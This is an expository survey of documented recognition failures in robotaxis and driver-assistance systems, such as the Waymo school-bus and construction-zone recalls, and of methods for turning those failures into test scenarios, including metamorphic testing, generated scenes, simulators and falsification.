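Waymo's first remedy kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at recognising floods. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

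Cars must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped, then drove on because their software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because of this in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

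Earlier versions of the software also had the rule about not blocking buses, but this behaviour began only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A change in one part had made an old rule in another part unsafe. Delecki and colleagues argued against checking each module separately because of this kind of fault.

That explanation may not cover every incident. In an early case in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a bus and then drove around its front while students were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the bus's lights and stop sign, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. In another case, it was a remote worker in Michigan who misidentified a school bus, according to Wilson (2026), *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

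Incidents continued after the recall. By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). In November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining came after Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Either the fix was incomplete or the cars had other problems with buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

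Another Zoox recall shows that a car can recognise a road user and still predict its movement wrongly. According to CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000* (2025), Zoox's software sometimes mispredicted the movement of a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped, so the car might be unable to avoid a crash.

A collision can also happen when recognition works. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

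If Waymo is right, a better detector would have made little difference, since no detector can find a child who is still hidden, but a lower speed might have helped. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the car should behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether it keeps to speed limits. The crash is no evidence either way on whether detectors miss children more often than adults, because it is a single case and the car had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

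### Construction zones and emergency scenes

Some incidents don't clearly belong to one type. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, decided on a recall in June, and submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA on 2 July.

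Waymo says its software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For Phoenix, it says the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area it gives both explanations, and a car swerving away from one hazard might enter a closed lane whether or not it has recognised the cones. The new software addresses both problems. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is useful because the software doesn't have to be certain.

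Seven cars made much the same mistake on one day, which would be unusual for human drivers. Robotaxis in a fleet often run the same software, so a weakness in one car is probably a weakness in all of them. That is why the recall covers 3,871 vehicles and lists the share with the defect as 100%. Those numbers are based on how many cars had the software, and most of the cars may never have entered a construction zone by mistake.

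Collisions with poles, gates and chains are harder to attribute to recognition failures. Federal investigators have examined reports of Waymo cars hitting roadway barriers, according to ConsumerAffairs. A chain is thin enough for a camera or lidar to miss, but a car might also detect it and wrongly judge that it could drive on, and the damage would look the same. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, and the NTSB's brief description doesn't make clear whether the car had detected it.

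Emergency scenes combine many of these difficulties. A car may have to recognise flashing lights, smoke, cones, parked fire engines and people directing traffic all at once, and then do something unusual. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

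Morrison called this inability a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a system that works as designed but is not capable enough for the situation. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers can more easily justify leaving a weakness unfixed if it affects only very unusual situations. A service that drives all day in a large city will regularly encounter fires and crashes, even if any one car seldom does.

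The letter states the regulator's position forcefully, but it is weak evidence about causes because it gives no number of incidents, names no companies, and groups failures of recognition with failures of response. For example, a car that blocks an ambulance may have recognised it but had no good plan for getting out of the way.

Driver-assistance systems may have similar trouble. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends. Feldman and colleagues' experiments suggest that flashing lights are a plausible cause of such a crash, but until investigators release the car's data, it will be unclear whether the software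 missed the patrol car or was even driving.

### Gaps in the records

Companies write their own recall reports, often with little technical detail. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its flood, construction and school bus reports, and Zoox left it blank in its smoke report. Descriptions elsewhere on the forms sometimes partly explain the cause, as with the school buses, but they don't include sensor data or the detector's confidence scores. NTSB's report on the Tempe crash is much more informative because investigators obtained the car's data and could trace how its software labeled the pedestrian from moment to moment.

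Crash records can be just as incomplete. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, but Tesla redacted other details of the report, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a recognition failure contributed to the crash. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. After investigating fatal crashes in which partly automated cars hit stationary vehicles, NTSB (2026) listed a lack of federal data requirements among the safety issues.

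Crash and recall records mostly leave out near misses. If a detector stops detecting a pedestrian for two seconds and she steps back onto the kerb, there is no crash to report and usually no recall. The developer may find the event in its own recordings, but the public won't hear of it. Crashes and recalls are therefore a poor guide to how often recognition fails, but they show that particular failures can happen outside a laboratory, and they can give testers a starting point for simulations.

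A count of incidents means little without the number of miles driven. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall report fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at that rate.

Miles are the wrong measure here because most of them are driven nowhere near a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week the previous autumn, the rate would have been about one citation for every 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations could be much higher, since many go unrecorded on buses without cameras. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the company didn't include that rate in its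 report, so readers can't make the comparison.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (a reduction of about 92%), according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The figure is Waymo's own, and the company benefits if its cars look safe. A fair comparison must also use human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities and account for unreported crashes.

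Still, modest errors in the comparison would not reverse a twelvefold difference. Waymo's cars may injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and also handle floods, school buses and fire scenes worse than most people would. Injury crash statistics may miss other kinds of harm, such as a car blocking a fire engine.

Tesla's safety statistics are more disputed. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that flaws in Tesla's method make the figures misleading and could encourage drivers to rely too much on FSD. Waymo's record can't settle that dispute because its cars use different sensors and have no one at the wheel, while FSD's results depend partly on how often drivers step in.

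Neither company's crash rate measures recognition directly. A low rate could mean that a car's detector rarely misses people, or that lidar, cautious driving or an alert driver makes up for its misses. Waymo's figure also covers pedestrians as a group, so it could hide a higher risk to children.

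## How is a documented failure turned into a test scenario?

To turn a miss rate into a scenario, which is a described sequence of traffic events that can be run repeatedly, testers have to add details. For example, the finding that detectors miss more children at night doesn't specify how far away the child is, how fast the car is going or what the car should do. With each added detail, testers risk testing something other than the original failure.

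Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the events in words. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h. A concrete scenario gives each quantity one exact value, which a simulator or a test track needs.

### A child crossing at night

The tester first records the conditions of the original failure. For example, Li and colleagues found that detectors missed 63% of children at night. The children were at least 50 pixels tall, mostly in full view, and on city streets, which usually have lamps. The record should also include the detector's version and confidence threshold.

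Next, the tester separates the possible causes. The detector may have missed the children because they looked small, because the street was dark, because of their clothes, or because it had trained on too few pictures of children. If thousands of pictures fail, software can sort them by shared traits. Speth, Jasper and colleagues did this for 43 kinds of traffic sign in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. Their network describes each picture with 16 numbers, which capture traits like brightness, blur and size. They adjusted those numbers until a sign classifier failed, then grouped the failing pictures with similar numbers. A group suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because its pictures may be both dark and blurred.

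The functional scenario might read: "At night, on an unlit street, a child walks out from between two parked cars into the path of an approaching car." This scenario goes beyond the evidence, because the children in the original pictures were mostly unobstructed and probably under street lamps. If the car hits the child, the cause may be the parked cars rather than the weakness that prompted the test. A careful tester therefore starts with a child in full view on a lit street, then switches off the lamps, and finally adds the parked cars.

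The ranges below are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Child's height | 0.95 to 1.45 m | 1.10 m |
| Clothing | Black, white, or black with reflective strips | Black |
| Light | No street lamps, headlights on low or high beam | Low beam |
| Distance from the car when the child steps out | 10 to 40 m | 15 m |
| Car's speed | 20 to 50 km/h | 30 km/h |

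In every version, the child walks at 5 km/h and the car passes one metre from the parked cars. With the exact values in the table, a car that doesn't brake reaches the child after 1.8 seconds, when she is 2.5 metres from the parked cars and still in its path. Braking to a stop takes about 5 metres, so the car has 10 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect her and apply the brakes.

Some other combinations are useless as tests. At 50 km/h the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so if the child appears 10 metres ahead, even a perfect detector can't prevent the collision. At 20 km/h and 40 metres, the car takes seven seconds to reach the child's path. By then she has walked 10 metres and is out of the way, so the car doesn't hit her even if the detector misses her.

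Three heights, three outfits, two headlight settings, four distances and four speeds give 288 concrete scenarios. Search algorithms can help choose among them, but the tester still has to decide what to compare the results with.

### The adult control and the pass criterion

If the car hits the child, it might have hit anyone in the same place, so the tester repeats the scenario with an adult 1.75 metres tall, in the same clothes and light, at the same distance and speeds. This is a matched control, a test that differs from the first in only one respect. If the car reliably stops for the adult and hits the child, something about the child made the difference.

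Keeping everything else equal is hard. A parked car about 1.5 metres tall hides the child completely but leaves the adult's head showing, so the approaching car has longer to detect the adult. Replacing the parked car with a van hides both.

Another control can test whether the detector misses the child because of the child's size in the image. An adult 24 metres away looks as tall in the image as the child does at 15 metres. If the detector finds the adult but misses the child, size alone can't explain the miss. Light from the headlights weakens with the square of distance, so the adult gets only about 40% as much as the child, which makes this result more convincing.

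The tester writes down what counts as a pass before the first run, because a tester who decides afterwards may be tempted to choose a criterion the car has already met. The whole car might pass if it doesn't touch the child in any of ten runs, and the detector might pass if it reports a person within half a second of her stepping out. They need separate criteria because lidar may detect the child even when the camera software misses her. The tester should also decide in advance what to do with runs in which the simulator crashes.

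### Altering recorded pictures

The cheapest way to produce a test is to alter an existing picture, for example by darkening it or adding fog. But it is hard to know the right answer for the new picture without paying somebody to label it. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether a program's answers to two related inputs are related in the expected way. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates the idea with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of −*x* can still check that a program's answer for −*x* is the negative of its answer for *x*.

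For driving, the simplest rule is that the answer should stay the same. *DeepTest* (2017) applied this to three networks that predict a steering angle from camera pictures. Its alterations included brightness, contrast, blur, fog, rain, and small shifts and rotations. Demanding exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, since a car can safely steer a little differently. An altered picture therefore counts as a failure only if

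(correct angle − predicted angle)² > λ × MSE

Here the correct angle is the label of the original picture, the predicted angle is the network's output for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ, which causes false alarms if it is too small and lets real errors through if it is too large. The rule also allows larger errors from less accurate networks. One of the three networks, Epoch, had twice the MSE of another, Rambo (0.10 against 0.05), so with the same λ its angle could be about 40% further from the correct one before it failed the test.

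Tests of object detectors also need to tolerate small differences. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns cars that share lidar data, warns that requiring identical results after an edit causes many false alarms because the detected boxes shift slightly.

No tolerance helps if the alteration changes the right answer. Shifting a road picture far enough sideways makes the car appear to be in a different part of its lane, so the steering should change. Turning a sunny road into a snowy one, as *DeepRoad* did, may also call for different steering because tyres grip less on snow. The rule that the output should stay the same is safer for a pedestrian detector, which should still detect a child after snow is added unless the snow covers her.

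Altering daytime pictures is a poor way to test whether a detector can spot a child at night. Software can darken a picture evenly, but at night headlights light the road unevenly and the camera picks up more noise. A detector that passes on darkened pictures might still fail on a real dark street.

### Adding objects to real streets

*Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) describes tests in which altering a picture changes the correct answer in a known way. Software cut cars and people out of some Cityscapes pictures and pasted them into others. Because each object's position was known, the software could update the correct labels automatically. It pasted an object only onto a road, at the same place in the frame as before, and only if the brightness roughly matched. In other pictures, it changed a car's colour.

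Five leading programs each labelled every pixel in 150,000 altered pictures. In 1,210 of the 750,000 results (0.16%), the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. Added cars caused 877 of these drops, added people 280 and colour changes 53. In one case, a program labelled a bus as a train after a pedestrian was pasted over part of it.

Many of the apparent failures were false alarms, because the altered picture could not have come from a real street. Some cars were the wrong size for their surroundings, had no shadow or had the wrong lighting, and one covered a person walking a dog. The researchers checked all the drops of at least 5 points and a tenth of the smaller ones:

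| Program | Invalid pictures, drop of 1 to 5 points | Invalid pictures, drop of 5 to 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% |

For four of the five programs, the larger drops were more often false alarms. A tester who starts with the largest drops may therefore see more invalid pictures first. Woodlief and colleagues consider the false-alarm rates tolerable because a person can dismiss an invalid picture in a few seconds. They also tried to train a classifier to reject such pictures, but it learned only to tell altered pictures from originals.

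Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-aware Fairness Test Generation*, used similar edits to look for bias between kinds of object. They inserted, deleted or rotated objects and tested commercial recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After they added two cats to a street picture, Microsoft's service recognised two of the 15 cars instead of three. They count an error rate above the average for all kinds of object as unfairness, and about 21% of the altered pictures revealed it. This criterion is weak because some rates must be above average unless all are equal, so the results are more useful as a list of objects to investigate than as a measure of bias.

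Newer image generators can draw an object into a scene with matching light and shadow. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used one of Google's Gemini models to insert 50 kinds of object into 29 street scenes. Pictures of the same scene differ only in the inserted object, so each serves as a control for the others. Some pairs of objects look alike but call for different responses, such as a pothole and a dark stain, or an upright cardboard box and a flattened one. A driving model that slows and steers around every dark patch passes the pothole test but fails the stain test. The objects also include a pedestrian and a person in a wheelchair, so testers can compare how a driving model responds to each on the same street.

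The researchers made a second version of every picture without the surrounding vehicles. If a model slows down only when other vehicles are present, it may be reacting to the traffic rather than the object.

Even people don't always agree on the right response. For each picture with traffic, three reviewers independently listed the acceptable actions, such as "slow down and keep lane". Their lists were identical for 78.5% of the pictures, and they settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed on 36% of the pictures of road hazards such as potholes. Tang and colleagues point out that answers about single pictures don't measure how safely a car drives.

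### New surroundings inside a simulator

Altered photographs allow only open-loop tests. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines generated pictures with a driving simulator to make a closed-loop test. A diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step, repaints the simulator's camera view to show, for example, a forest or a dust storm. The driving software steers using the repainted picture, and the simulator then moves the car and produces the next view. Diffusion models take about a second or more per picture, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate them, which takes 12 milliseconds per picture.

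They compared three ways of repainting:

- Instruction editing changes the whole picture according to a written request, such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then adjusts the whole picture so that the old and new parts fit together.

A separate program compared the shape of the road before and after editing, and discarded pictures in which the shape had changed too much. It rejected about 48% of the pictures from instruction editing, under 1% from inpainting and 12% from inpainting with refinement. The researchers also excluded rain and snow, because these can change how a car should steer.

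Baresi and colleagues checked this program by asking people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of pictures. People reached a consensus on 87 pairs, and in three of these the program had accepted a picture with a different road. The researchers report this as a 3% error rate, but the program had accepted only 51 of the 87, so about 6% of the accepted pictures were invalid. The true rate may be higher, because the 21 pairs without a consensus were probably the hardest to judge.

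Four lane-keeping programs left the lane or hit something 600 times with the repainted views, compared with 31 times under the simulator's own conditions. But 411 of the 600 failures came from instruction editing, whose pictures people rated as the least realistic. Some of those failures may be reactions to strange pictures that no car would encounter, so the 189 failures from the other two methods are better evidence of a weakness in the driving software.

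### Scenes written as programs

The child scenario requires control over exact distances and sizes. Image generators offer little, but Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, offers much more. A Scenic program for this scenario would place parked cars along a kerb, put a child in the gap between two of them, and give her height and distance as ranges. This program is a logical scenario. Each run draws exact values from the ranges to produce a concrete scenario and sends it to a simulator.

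The tester can also add conditions, such as requiring a parked van to hide the child at the start, and Scenic discards any sampled scene that doesn't meet them. The tester creates the adult control by replacing the child with an adult and keeping the other values the same.

OpenSCENARIO is a standard file format for describing who moves where and when, and several simulators can read it. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published testing methods use neither OpenSCENARIO nor Scenic, mainly because moving traffic is complicated to describe. Without a shared format, a scenario written for one simulator may be hard to use in another.

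### Learned simulators and test dummies

A conventional simulator draws the street with game graphics. A learned world simulator is a neural network trained on driving recordings. It generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's latest action. Its images can look more like real footage, and nobody has to model the street by hand. One such system, UniSim, turns a recording of a single drive into a simulation with several sensors.

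Learned simulators have a weakness because the network has only learned how things usually move. Baresi and colleagues argued in 2024 that these simulators were a poor choice for testing whole cars, because their training recordings contained few or no collisions and the simulators could show a crash that would not really happen. *AutoMT* (2025) used a driving world model called VISTA to produce some of its test videos. People rated 64.5% of 118 tests above neutral for consistency with the original scene, but complained that some looked blurry and unnaturally smooth.

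This weakness matters in the scenario of the child at night. A simulator trained on few recordings of children on dark streets may render them badly. A detector may be weak there for the same reason, and a tester would then struggle to tell whether the detector or the simulator caused a miss.

On a test track, the car, its sensors and the darkness are real, but a dummy replaces the child, and it may reflect light or move its legs differently from a real child. Physical tests are also slow. IIHS did only about four runs for each combination of clothing and light in its night tests. At four runs each, the 288 child scenarios would take 1,152 runs, not counting adult controls. A practical compromise is to run the full set in simulation and repeat a few scenarios on a track, including some that the car passed in simulation.

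Official track tests use the same division into words and numbers. Testers choose a template, such as an adult crossing the road, and then vary speeds and positions. Parashar and Fan (2026) object in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* that these fixed templates leave out circumstances like roadworks and can't adapt to a particular car's weaknesses.

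### From crash reports to simulations

Instead of hand-written templates, Parashar and Fan used language models to turn US records of crashes involving self-driving cars into simulations. Each record lists facts such as the type of road and how the vehicles were moving, and most include a written account. They started with 2,295 crashes and removed those whose accounts had been blacked out, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were driving straight ahead or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements.

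Software sorted these 235 into 20 groups of similar crashes, and the researchers made one scenario for each group. GPT-5.2 did this in three steps:

1. It rewrote the written account, leaving out irrelevant details and anything the simulator couldn't reproduce.
2. It converted the new account into road types, positions and speeds.
3. After a trial run, it adjusted the numbers to bring the vehicles closer together.

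The 20 scenarios are a poor sample of real crashes because the filter on movement, used mainly to suit the simulator, removed 88% of the crashes that had written accounts. The templates also describe encounters between two vehicles, so this method would not produce the child scenario.

The conversion also introduced errors. Three of the 20 scenarios don't match the facts in their template. For one group, the records contained no useful account, so the language model generated a fictitious one. In another group, both vehicles were turning left, but the rewritten account has the self-driving car going straight.

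One of these errors probably affected the results. The simulated car crashed before the third step in four scenarios, all of which included roadworks. According to the researchers' tables, one of the four should not have included them. Parashar and Fan note that the car often hit the cones, so the language model probably caused that crash by adding the roadworks.

The simulated car followed a fixed set of driving rules and had no image recognition, so none of these crashes was a recognition failure. Parashar and Fan leave tests of vision to future work.

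Ji and colleagues used a language model to turn crash reports from California into 33 starting scenarios. Their software added conditions one at a time, such as different weather or another vehicle's manoeuvre, to produce a branching tree for each report and 4,373 scenarios in all. This makes causes easier to separate, because if the car copes with one scenario and fails in the next one along the branch, the added condition is the likely trigger. The tests exposed 1,788 unexpected behaviours in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ji and colleagues traced some to specific faults in its code, which is stronger evidence than a count of failures.

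### Variants that keep the original cause

After developers fix a fault, they need to know whether it's gone. Repeating the original scenario isn't enough, because the fix may work only for that scenario's exact values. They also need variants that would fail for the same reason. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such variants automatically in *Bug2Scenario*.

One study began with 30 failures of Autoware in simulation. For each one, a language model used the recorded evidence to describe what had gone wrong and what any variant of the scenario must preserve. If the car had hit a vehicle that was partly blocking its route, for example, the variants had to keep a vehicle on the route but could change the weather or that vehicle's position. The language model proposed changes in general terms, and ordinary software turned them into exact coordinates. This division of work makes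 sense because language models can easily make the mistake of placing a vehicle off the road or inside another one.

The researchers ran 180 variants and reviewed each one. They compared them with 180 variants from a simpler method, in which the language model received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure:

| Was the original cause still present? | Bug2Scenario | Simpler method |
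|---|---|---|
| Clearly yes | 65 | 53 |
| Partly or uncertain | 34 | 27 |
| No | 81 | 100 |

Even with the better method, only 36% of the variants clearly kept the original cause of failure. The car failed in 94 of the 180 variants, so at least 29 of those failures were not clear repeats of the original. In one case, the simpler method turned a collision with a vehicle on the car's route into a red-light violation, so a developer who treated it as the original fault would investigate the wrong problem.

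The evidence that Bug2Scenario beats the simpler method is mixed. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one between 65 and 53 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The advantage is clearer if uncertain cases count as successes (99 against 80). For failures that involved a collision, which matter most for safety, only 11% of Bug2Scenario's variants clearly kept the cause, compared with 15% for the simpler method. With 72 variants from each method, that is a difference of three variants, which could easily be chance.

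For nine of the 30 failures, none of the first variants clearly preserved the original cause. Cao and colleagues gave a language model the results and let it try again for up to four more rounds. It succeeded for three of the nine, all within the first two extra rounds.

This kind of drift could also affect the child scenario. Suppose a developer retrains the detector on more pictures of children and then tests 20 new variants. The retraining will look less effective than it was if the car fails some variants because the child steps out too close for any car to stop, and more effective if other variants put her under a street lamp. The tester should check that the old detector fails on each variant because it misses the child.

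### Checking whether a test is valid

Realism ratings only partly measure whether a picture is a good test. A realistic picture can be a bad test if, for example, added fog completely hides a child the car should detect, while an artificial-looking picture can still have a clear right answer. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people rated simulated pictures of road lanes 3.89 for naturalness on average and real ones 3.98. The small gap makes it less likely that crude graphics caused the failures, but the scores don't show that the test's expected answers are correct.

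The share of valid tests depends heavily on the kind of picture. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that people accepted about 96% of generated handwritten digits as valid. For ImageNet photographs, they accepted all the images from two generators but only 60% from a third, and they agreed with one another on only half of the third generator's images. Street scenes are closer to photographs than to digits, so the high rate for digits is weak evidence that generated street scenes will be valid.

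Checking every picture by hand is slow, but automatic checkers are unreliable. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) cites work in which such checkers agreed with people at most 78% of the time. Many also reject pictures unlike their training data, which is a serious drawback when testing unfamiliar conditions. For example, a checker trained mostly on adults in daylight might reject a valid picture of a child at night.

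Some researchers now use vision-language models to check whether generated driving pictures look realistic. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), such models classified 80% to 84% of generated pictures as realistic, compared with 97% to 99% of unaltered ones from the nuScenes dataset. These models are themselves image recognition programs, so they may miss faults that a person would notice.

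The same researchers also looked for the failures in real driving footage and found similar ones. This is better evidence than a realism score because it doesn't depend on the generated pictures. In the example of the child at night, a tester could search a car's recordings for children on dark streets and check whether the detector missed them too.

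## How do testers search for failures that nobody has recorded?

Testers can use a method called falsification, in which software runs a simulation, measures how close the car came to breaking a stated safety requirement, and uses the result to choose the next simulation. This can uncover failures that no crash report or picture collection contains, but many of the crashes it finds are unavoidable or nearly identical to one another.

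*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often a system fails. A method that works for one aim can be useless for another. For example, a search that steers towards crashes produces far more of them than ordinary traffic would, so its results don't give a crash rate.

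### Why random sampling is slow

The simplest approach is to draw values at random from a scenario's ranges and run the simulation many times. If a car fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the car fails once in 10,000 runs. Then 2,000 random runs have only an 18% chance of including a failure, and it takes about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

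Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator that took about 47 seconds per run, so 30,000 runs would take more than 16 days. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck did not crash in 2,000 random runs, but that result is still compatible with a crash about once every 700 runs. A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of runs, so random sampling finds failures easily when the driver is poor.

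### Searching only where recognition matters

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) narrows the search by first working out where a recognition error could matter. Its main example is an automatic emergency brake in a simulated car approaching a stationary one. The car starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph and a distance between 0 and 60 metres. Radar measures the distance once the obstacle is within 30 metres. Beyond that, the brake relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect a vehicle ahead. The number of possible camera pictures has more than four million digits, so no search could cover them all.

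The requirement is that the car never hits the obstacle. As a formula, it is

G(¬(*dist*(*t*) ≤ 0))

*dist*(*t*) is the distance to the obstacle at time *t*, ¬ means "not" and G means "at all times". The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements about quantities that change over time. Software can also use the formula to compute a safety margin, which for this requirement is the smallest distance during the run. A negative margin means a crash. The margin helps guide a search, because a run with 1 metre to spare is closer to failure than one with 10 metres.

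The search has five steps:

1. Simulate many combinations of speed and distance with a perfect classifier.
2. Simulate the same combinations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep only the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one.
4. Generate pictures that match those combinations, and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Put each misclassified picture into the full simulation and check whether the car crashes.

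If no picture causes a crash, the software revises the set of combinations and tries again until it finds a crash or runs out of time. The first two steps are cheap because they need no pictures, and they sort the combinations by what recognition can change:

| Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | Better recognition would not help |
| No crash | No crash | Recognition errors do no harm |
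| No crash | Crash | The outcome depends on recognition |

This sorting assumes that the worst a classifier can do is be wrong all the time. That is reasonable for a simple braking system but not for every car. In the Tempe crash, a constant wrong label might have done less harm than the changing labels, which erased the pedestrian's earlier positions.

### Results for three networks

Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the image. They tested two general-purpose classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations. AlexNet recognised the car less often than Inception-v3 and tended to miss it when it was in the middle of the road, between the two lanes.

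They then ran the full simulation for six combinations of speed and distance at which an error by AlexNet might cause a crash:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Safety margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 m | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 m | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 m | Crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 m | No crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 m | No crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 m | No crash |

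The large negative margins suggest that the simulated car keeps going after the impact. The researchers reran the 27 and 31 mph crashes with the obstacle moved to one side, where AlexNet should recognise it, and changed nothing else. The car then stopped with 9.09 and 12.41 metres to spare, which is good evidence that the misclassification caused those crashes.

The emergency brake also seems to be at fault. A real car at 25 mph can stop in about 9 metres, and the radar covers the last 30 metres, so a well-designed brake should have prevented the first crash even without the camera.

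For Inception-v3, the researchers investigated a single isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 metres away. At that distance the brake uses only radar, so the error did not affect braking. A tester who looked only at the classifier would have counted it as a failure.

The researchers trained the third network, a small one, to detect cows in a driving simulator. It was 95% accurate on ordinary test pictures. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of errors. Most of the misclassified pictures they tried in the simulator led to a collision with the cow, though they don't give a count. They skipped the comparison of perfect and always-wrong classifiers in this test.

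Reducing a picture to three numbers makes the search possible but limits what it can find. If AlexNet had trouble with white cars, for example, this search would have missed the problem because the colour of the car never changed.

### Adaptive stress testing

Compositional falsification gives no preference to likely failures over far-fetched ones, but adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Engineers first used it on software that prevents collisions between aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

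A learning program controls the car's surroundings instead of the car. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a small error in her measured position. The simulator moves everything forward and reports whether a failure has occurred and how likely the disturbance was. The program learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward:

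- At each step before a failure, the reward is log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the chosen disturbance *a*.
- When a failure occurs, the reward is 0 and the run ends.
- If the run ends without a failure, there is a large penalty.

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and less likely disturbances reduce the program's total reward more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program gets the highest total by finding the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Suppose one crash needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, for a total of −4.6. Another needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.001, for a total of −7.0. The first crash has the higher total and is about 11 times as likely.

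Many versions also make the final penalty larger the farther the car was from a collision. Otherwise the program would learn nothing from its early runs, which may all end without a crash.

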